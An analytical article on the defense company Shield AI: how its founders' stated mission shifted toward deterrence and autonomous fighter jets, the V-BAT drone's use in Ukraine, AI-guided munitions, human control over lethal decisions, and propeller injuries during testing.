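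### The plan from the start, or a new purpose?

Ryan says the food chain was the plan from the start. Brandon told The War Zone that he began in 2015 with a vision of 2035 that included fighter jets, and that he and Ryan had to "stair step" toward it because they had no money. Shield AI has also given the year of that vision as 2030.

When the company was young, its founders publicly set a goal of bringing American and civilian casualties in ground combat to zero by 2030, according to Fast Company's *How Veterans Turned Entrepreneurs Are Disrupting The Pentagon’s Weapons Program* (2017). The goal is hugely ambitious, but it concerns soldiers and bystanders on the ground.

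Other early descriptions allow for later products but don't suggest jets. Fast Company calls the quadcopter Shield AI's "first product". The seed investor Homebrew wrote in *Shield AI: Artificially Intelligent Systems That Save Lives* (2017) that the company was "starting with" quadcopters, and named police, fire and forestry departments as future customers. *Careers at Shield AI*, an undated a16z description that reads like an early one, describes the "initial focus" as the last few miles of the battlefield, which high-flying sensors cannot see. It says the company would fill those miles with swarms of small robots, which would eventually outnumber soldiers in combat areas. It mentions aircraft only as one of the things that would release the robots.

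This last description is the most useful for settling the matter, if it is as old as it seems. It shows that the founders already planned to go far beyond Nova by sending small machines everywhere to gather information, which was a different plan from flying fighter jets.

Brandon's own statements also changed. In May 2020, when Shield AI (2020) announced an award, he said the founders had started the company to provide intelligence from places where people would otherwise risk their lives to get it. Four years later he told Struta that they had started it so that AI would pilot and command everything. The "aha" moment fits poorly with the later version, because if he had already decided that AI should fly every fighter, he would hardly have needed an F-18 pilot to tell him that his software could be useful in one. Perhaps he had the larger idea first and his friend showed him that it could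 start with the quadcopter's software, though Brandon doesn't tell it that way.

The founders' early silence about jets is weaker evidence than it looks that they had no plan for them. Investors already thought the quadcopter was a dumb business, and the three founders would have sounded mad if they had promised robot fighters as well. The purchases don't disprove a plan either, because people often buy what they had hoped to build. A document from the time would settle the question, such as a slide with a jet on it from one of the 55 investor meetings of 2015 and 2016, but neither brother has pointed to one in telling the story. Ryan's remark in 2017 that he joined because of Brandon's "inspiring vision of artificially intelligent machines that would save lives" is consistent with either reading.

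The closest thing to such a document is Ryan's August 2019 post, which includes the words "well beyond". Shield AI published it in the same year that Brandon says the company was discussing software for fighters. Ryan also wrote in the post that the founders had set out to create "a defining company" in defense technology. Two years later, in Shield AI's funding announcement, he said he wanted it to become a "21st century defense prime", meaning one of the large contractors that sell major systems directly to the government. No company was going to become one by selling only quadcopters. Kahn (2021), in *A.I. is letting this company build a new kind of defense contractor*, thought Shield AI might be the first new prime of the century.

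On this evidence, the founders probably wanted to go beyond buildings from the beginning. The fighter jet seems to have entered the plan later, between Brandon's talk with the F-18 pilot and the discussions of 2019, and Heron's victory then made the ability to fly one something the company could buy. Ryan's food chain is a fair description of the route Shield AI took, but it is more precise than anything the three founders are known to have said in 2015 about what they intended.

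## Protection explained as deterrence, 2024 to 2026

By 2025 Ryan was describing protecting service members and civilians largely as preventing wars. In their Shield AI anniversary letter that June, he and Brandon wrote that protecting people with AI would also contribute to "global stability", and closed with "The greatest victory requires no war." In January 2026 Ryan told the SciTech Forum of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics that "air power is the only way to deter war", according to Aerospace America.

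He also said there that when people asked him in 2015 what success would be, he answered lives saved, people brought home safely and "war averted". The first two match what the founders said in their early years. The third seems to be missing from their early interviews and announcements, and their public goal in 2017, to end casualties in ground combat, implied that ground combat would continue. By October 2024, Brandon was talking about deterrence. He told MacColl (2024), in *Shield AI’s Founder on Death, Drones in Ukraine, and the AI Weapon*, that deterrence tends to come with radical new technology, such as the atom bomb or stealth, and that AI would bring its next era.

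### From saved lives to a fighter jet

Ryan argues that preventing a war protects both service members and civilians, because wars kill both. He says air power prevents wars, but enemies now have missiles that can reach the airfields it depends on. He concludes that the United States and its allies need combat aircraft that can take off and land anywhere, and software that can fly them through jamming.

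Ryan doesn't argue for his claim about air power, at least in Aerospace America's report. The word "only" is hard to defend, since nuclear weapons, navies and alliances deter wars too. Brandon's view is less absolute. He told Masters of Scale that nuclear weapons deter nuclear war, that the aircraft carrier and its escorts are America's main conventional deterrent, and that millions of drones will be the next one. Carriers and drones are both forms of air power, so the brothers may disagree less than they seem to, though buying a million cheap drones is very different from buying a fleet of fighter jets.

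Brandon's evidence is the war in Ukraine, which deterrence failed to prevent. If Ukraine had put hundreds of thousands of drones on its border a week before the invasion, he said, "I promise you that Putin would not have invaded," a claim nobody can check. Ryan had told CSIS that Ukraine was making well over a million and a half drones a year and the front lines still didn't really move. When his host, Gregory Allen, pointed out that Ukraine had not fallen, Ryan agreed that this was fair. The stalemate gives Brandon some support, because an invader who foresees one may decide not to invade. But Russia has kept fighting for years despite the stalemate, so the prospect of one might not have deterred it.

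The claim about airfields is better supported. In Defense One's *US-made jam-resistant drones helped Ukrainians cut through Russia EW* (2024), Brandon said that airfields in Ukraine are highly vulnerable because the enemy watches and attacks them, which makes them a bad place for aircraft that need a runway. Ryan extends this to "every airfield in the world", which is probably too strong, though any runway is large and can't move.

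His answer is X-BAT, a 23,000-pound uncrewed combat jet that takes off and lands on its tail, as the V-BAT does. Shield AI planned a range of more than 2,000 nautical miles and expected to need about $1 billion to make the jet operational, according to Bloomberg Government's *Shield AI Debuts Plans for New AI-Powered Fighter Jet* (2025). Ryan compares such aircraft to stealth in importance. Combat jets have landed vertically for decades, so what is new is doing it with that range and no pilot. X-BAT will still need fuel, weapons and mechanics wherever it lands, and an enemy can attack those, although they are easier to move than a runway.

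When Ryan spoke in January 2026, X-BAT had not flown. In July, the company announced in Shield AI's *Newsroom* that it had lit the engine, which it said cleared the path to vertical flight. In October the Navy added $150 million to its agreement, and Shield AI (2026) put combined company and government investment at $400 million. When the company unveiled X-BAT, it aimed for military operations in 2028, but two months later Mathews reported that production would start in 2029.

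Brandon called X-BAT the next part of a "simple but ambitious master plan" to prove the value of autonomy, spread it to other domains and "reimagine airpower", according to Shephard Media's *Shield AI unveils new autonomous VTOL fighter jet concept*. The plan fits the food chain, but he described it after the company had carried out much of it.

### The V-BAT in Ukraine

The best evidence for the last part of Ryan's argument, that aircraft need autonomy to survive jamming, comes from Ukraine. Jamming defeated the first V-BATs that Shield AI sent there. Nathan Michael, the chief technology officer, told Mathews that those aircraft did not have Hivemind on board. Ryan said the company could either focus elsewhere or solve the problem. Its engineers then spent about eight months putting Hivemind into the V-BAT.

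When they returned in 2024, the Ukrainians had told them to expect GPS to work up to about 200 feet, where Ukraine's own jammers, which protect against Russian attack, would cut it off. The engineers designed the V-BAT to start with GPS on the ground and switch to another method of navigation at that height. But the aircraft lost GPS at about two feet. It flew some 60 kilometers in the wrong direction while Ukrainians and Shield AI employees chased it with a laptop, trying to locate it. They found it circling and brought it down in a sunflower field.

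The team changed the software within 24 hours and flew again. On the mission that followed, the V-BAT located a Russian SA-11, a surface-to-air missile system that Ryan valued at about $100 million, and the Ukrainians destroyed it. Ryan agreed when Allen called the V-BAT the "spotter". It supplied coordinates accurate enough to aim at, and someone else fired. Brandon told Defense One that the operators launched the V-BAT about 40 kilometers from the front, flew it 100 kilometers past the front line and called in HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher.

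Independent reporting supports the main claim. Mathews saw Ukrainian documents that recorded two successful tests in the summer of 2024. In the first, the V-BAT withstood two days of attempts to bring it down with seven jammers. In the second, it flew a 60-mile mission and spotted a Russian missile system, which the Ukrainians then hit with a rocket. Defense One obtained a Ukrainian military report on the June trials and noted that a Ukrainian operator had backed Brandon's account in The Wall Street Journal. The only evidence for the runaway flight and the overnight repair is Ryan's own account. He had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure, but the quick repair supported his argument to CSIS that the Pentagon should approve software changes faster.

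Ryan said in June 2025 that the V-BAT had since flown more than 170 sorties in the war, all entirely without GPS. Not all of those were combat missions, because the company's April count of over 130 included operator training, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Surpasses 130 V-BAT Sorties in Ukraine*. Shield AI told Mathews that its drones had carried out more than 35 missions in 2025 and identified more than 200 targets. A mission can take several flights, but training probably made up a good part of the 170.

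In January 2026 Ryan went further and called the V-BAT the only effective long-range reconnaissance and targeting asset in the war. A Ukrainian operator quoted in *Ukraine Using American Drones for Intelligence Collection Inside Russia* (Anzalone, 2026) said his side also used "a few other systems", though none had the V-BAT's range, which makes it the best of several. The V-BAT can operate without GPS, but it still needs a connection to report targets before they move, and for that it uses Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service.

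Soldiers used Nova to learn what was behind a door, whereas gunners use the V-BAT to learn where to fire. Mathews reports that in April 2025 one V-BAT flew about 80 kilometers into Russian-held territory over two days and helped the Ukrainians destroy two headquarters and barracks from which Russian crews controlled attack drones. The strike very likely protected Ukrainians by attacking the people who threatened them. Ryan did not mention targeting when he explained the mission in 2019, but by 2025 he was presenting it to CSIS as a gap the company could fill.

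The war in Ukraine is also a poor test of deterrence, because it had already begun. The V-BAT's success there is evidence that autonomy works under jamming and helps an army already at war.

### AI on every weapon

Ryan told CSIS that nobody can "just fire a million and a half things down range and hope for effect". Someone has to know where the targets are and whether the weapons hit them. Shield AI has since become more directly involved in strikes. *DSEI 2025* (Rozouvan, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the company began testing the V-BAT with a Ukrainian loitering munition, a drone that waits in the air and then dives into its target. The tests were meant to speed up the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. In 2024, Brandon told Defense One that the company had already launched a small laser-guided munition from the V-BAT.

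By June 2026 Hivemind was also helping to guide munitions. Ryan said in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* that weapons assisted by Hivemind hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts. That could be a large improvement where jamming has made GPS-guided weapons miss, but judging it requires knowing which weapons he meant, how many were fired and how often they hit without Hivemind. A high hit rate also reduces the danger to people near a target, though it does not help if the wrong target was chosen.

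At CSIS, Ryan said the end state he wanted was "mass deployment of hyper intelligent AI on every vehicle or weapon in the arsenal". Allen had just mentioned Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and the long dispute over whether America should bring AI into warfare at all. Ryan did not address the dispute, which was easy to avoid because Allen finished by asking where the technology stood and where it should go. But Ryan's answer to the second part assumed that AI should go into every weapon.

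### Who decides to kill

The founders' position on who should decide to use lethal force comes from Brandon. Ryan did not address the question at CSIS, and Aerospace America reports nothing from him on it. Brandon told MacColl in 2024 that killing "is a human decision and it will always be a human decision", and he told Masters of Scale in 2026 that this was the policy of Shield AI, the US military and NATO. MacColl agreed that the US military did not buy fully autonomous weapons, but said it did not forbid companies to develop them. When she asked what Shield AI would do if the military changed its position, Brandon called it "a crazy hypothetical".

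His other predictions make the promise harder to interpret. He told MacColl that one person could command a million drones. Someone who approved one target every second without sleeping would need more than 11 days to approve a million. The commander would therefore have to give general orders and leave the software to choose among the targets that fit them. Brandon seems to have something like this in mind when he says the system will help carry out the "commander's intent". He also said that these systems will not make lethal decisions "if humans have not allowed them to do so", which is a weaker assurance than saying a person makes every lethal decision.

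Hivemind's main selling point is that it keeps working when jamming cuts communications, but nobody can confirm a target then. The decision would still be recognizably human if a person chose a particular missile launcher before the link went down. If the software has to find the launcher first, much more depends on how well it can tell a launcher from a truck.

Critics of autonomous weapons object that protecting one's own forces does not necessarily protect the people they target, even if a person approves every shot. Nova largely avoided this problem because a soldier who knows there is a family behind the door is less likely to shoot them. When a V-BAT finds a target 100 kilometers away, the operator is already fairly safe, and the people near the target depend on the judgment of whoever selects it. A government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may also be quicker to use force.

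Brandon's reply is that AI will make the battlefield "more precise and less destructive". He told Masters of Scale that for every strike in his time, American forces called off 25 because of the risk to civilians or doubt about who was in a building. He admitted that the military had made mistakes, but said its successes outnumbered them 1,000 to one. These are offhand figures. More importantly, the restraint he describes came from analysts and officers who studied each target. That is a good argument for keeping them and giving them time, but it does not show that a faster kill chain would be as careful.

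Shield AI can't always check whether its customers protected civilians, either, though it can still say that this is its aim. Brandon said that about two-thirds of the company's revenue in the previous year came from abroad and that allied customers can choose not to share what happens on their missions. He trusts the State Department to decide which countries should have the technology.

Deterrence answers the critics better than precision does, because a war that never starts kills nobody on either side. But it answers them only if the weapons do prevent war, which the brothers mostly assert rather than support with evidence.

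### Injuries to the people the mission names

In April 2024 a V-BAT tipped over during a test with the US Navy. A service member rushed to catch it, accidentally grabbed the propeller and lost the tops of three fingers, according to a summary of the Navy's investigation that Mathews obtained. Witnesses said poor signal delayed contact with emergency services by 45 minutes. Shield AI says a qualified employee treated him immediately and arranged transport to the nearest medical facility.

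"Aviation is dangerous. Machines are complicated," Ryan told Mathews, blaming a "Swiss cheese situation". Safety specialists use that term for an accident in which the holes in several layers of protection line up. Shield AI was responsible for at least two of the holes. The Navy found that its preflight briefing lacked sufficient emergency instructions and that its tip-over training included no practical exercises. In an undated sales listing, Shield AI described the V-BAT as "So safe you can get hands on during takeoff and landing".

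The V-BAT fleet stopped flying for two weeks, and customers delayed contracts. Shield AI added a warning near the propeller and extensive hands-on training, and later made the aircraft able to launch and land without anyone's help. Ryan called the Forbes article that first reported the accident "sensationalized". He denied that the company had deeper safety problems or that the accident had anything to do with his decision to step down as chief executive.

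He also told Forbes in 2025 that the V-BAT was now "just a radically better airplane". On 12 May 2026 another V-BAT propeller severed two fingers of a Romanian Navy official and fractured a third during a Shield AI training exercise off Texas. Reuters (2026), which interviewed 21 people, including former employees, revealed the injury and described years of technical and safety problems. Shield AI blamed a violation of safety procedures and denied that the product was defective, according to Hoodline's *Texas Drone Drill Turns Bloody For Romanian Navy Officer* (2026).

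UAS Vision's *Whistleblowers Reveal Severed Fingers and 50 Crashes During Shield AI V-Bat Testing* reports about 50 crashes. Later that June, Jeff Mabry, the new head of the V-BAT program, defended its record in Shield AI's *V-BAT* (2026). He cited more than 13,000 missions and a perfect pass rate in Navy audits, and said most mishaps caused only minor damage. He did not mention either injury.

Both of the injured people served in a navy, and Shield AI exists to protect service members. Their two injuries do not cancel out the lives that the V-BAT may have saved in Ukraine, and no company can remove all risk from aviation. Ryan said in 2018 that customers would use the company's products only if they trusted them. Sailors who handle a V-BAT have to trust the company's instructions as well as its software, and in 2024 the Navy found those instructions inadequate.

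### "Shield" and "autonomous pilots"

The company also changed its name in late 2026. It still called itself Shield AI when it announced the Navy money on 8 October. On 5 November it used "Shield" when it announced that it was buying a radar maker, in *Shield to acquire Echodyne in a transaction valued at $5.3 billion* (Shield AI, 2026). Fletcher's *Shield AI to acquire radar maker Echodyne to bust drones* (2026) used the old name the same day. Gary Steele, Ryan's successor, had already used the short form in a May letter to employees, writing that "Shield is entering its next phase" (Shield AI, 2026).

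Shield AI was also moving away from the term "AI pilot", though not consistently. When Shield AI (2026) announced an Air Force production contract in June, it said it was building "the world's best autonomous solutions". When Shield AI (2026) announced in August that X-BAT would be the official autonomous aircraft of the Army-Navy football game, it again used the phrase "the world's best AI pilots".

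By 25 November, Shield AI's *What We Do* described Brandon, in its company history, as imagining "autonomous pilots" in every military aircraft, drone, ship, satellite and submarine. The earlier wording was "AI pilots". The company does not appear to have explained either change or given an exact date for the new wording. The page still gives the company's mission as "to protect service members and civilians with intelligent systems".
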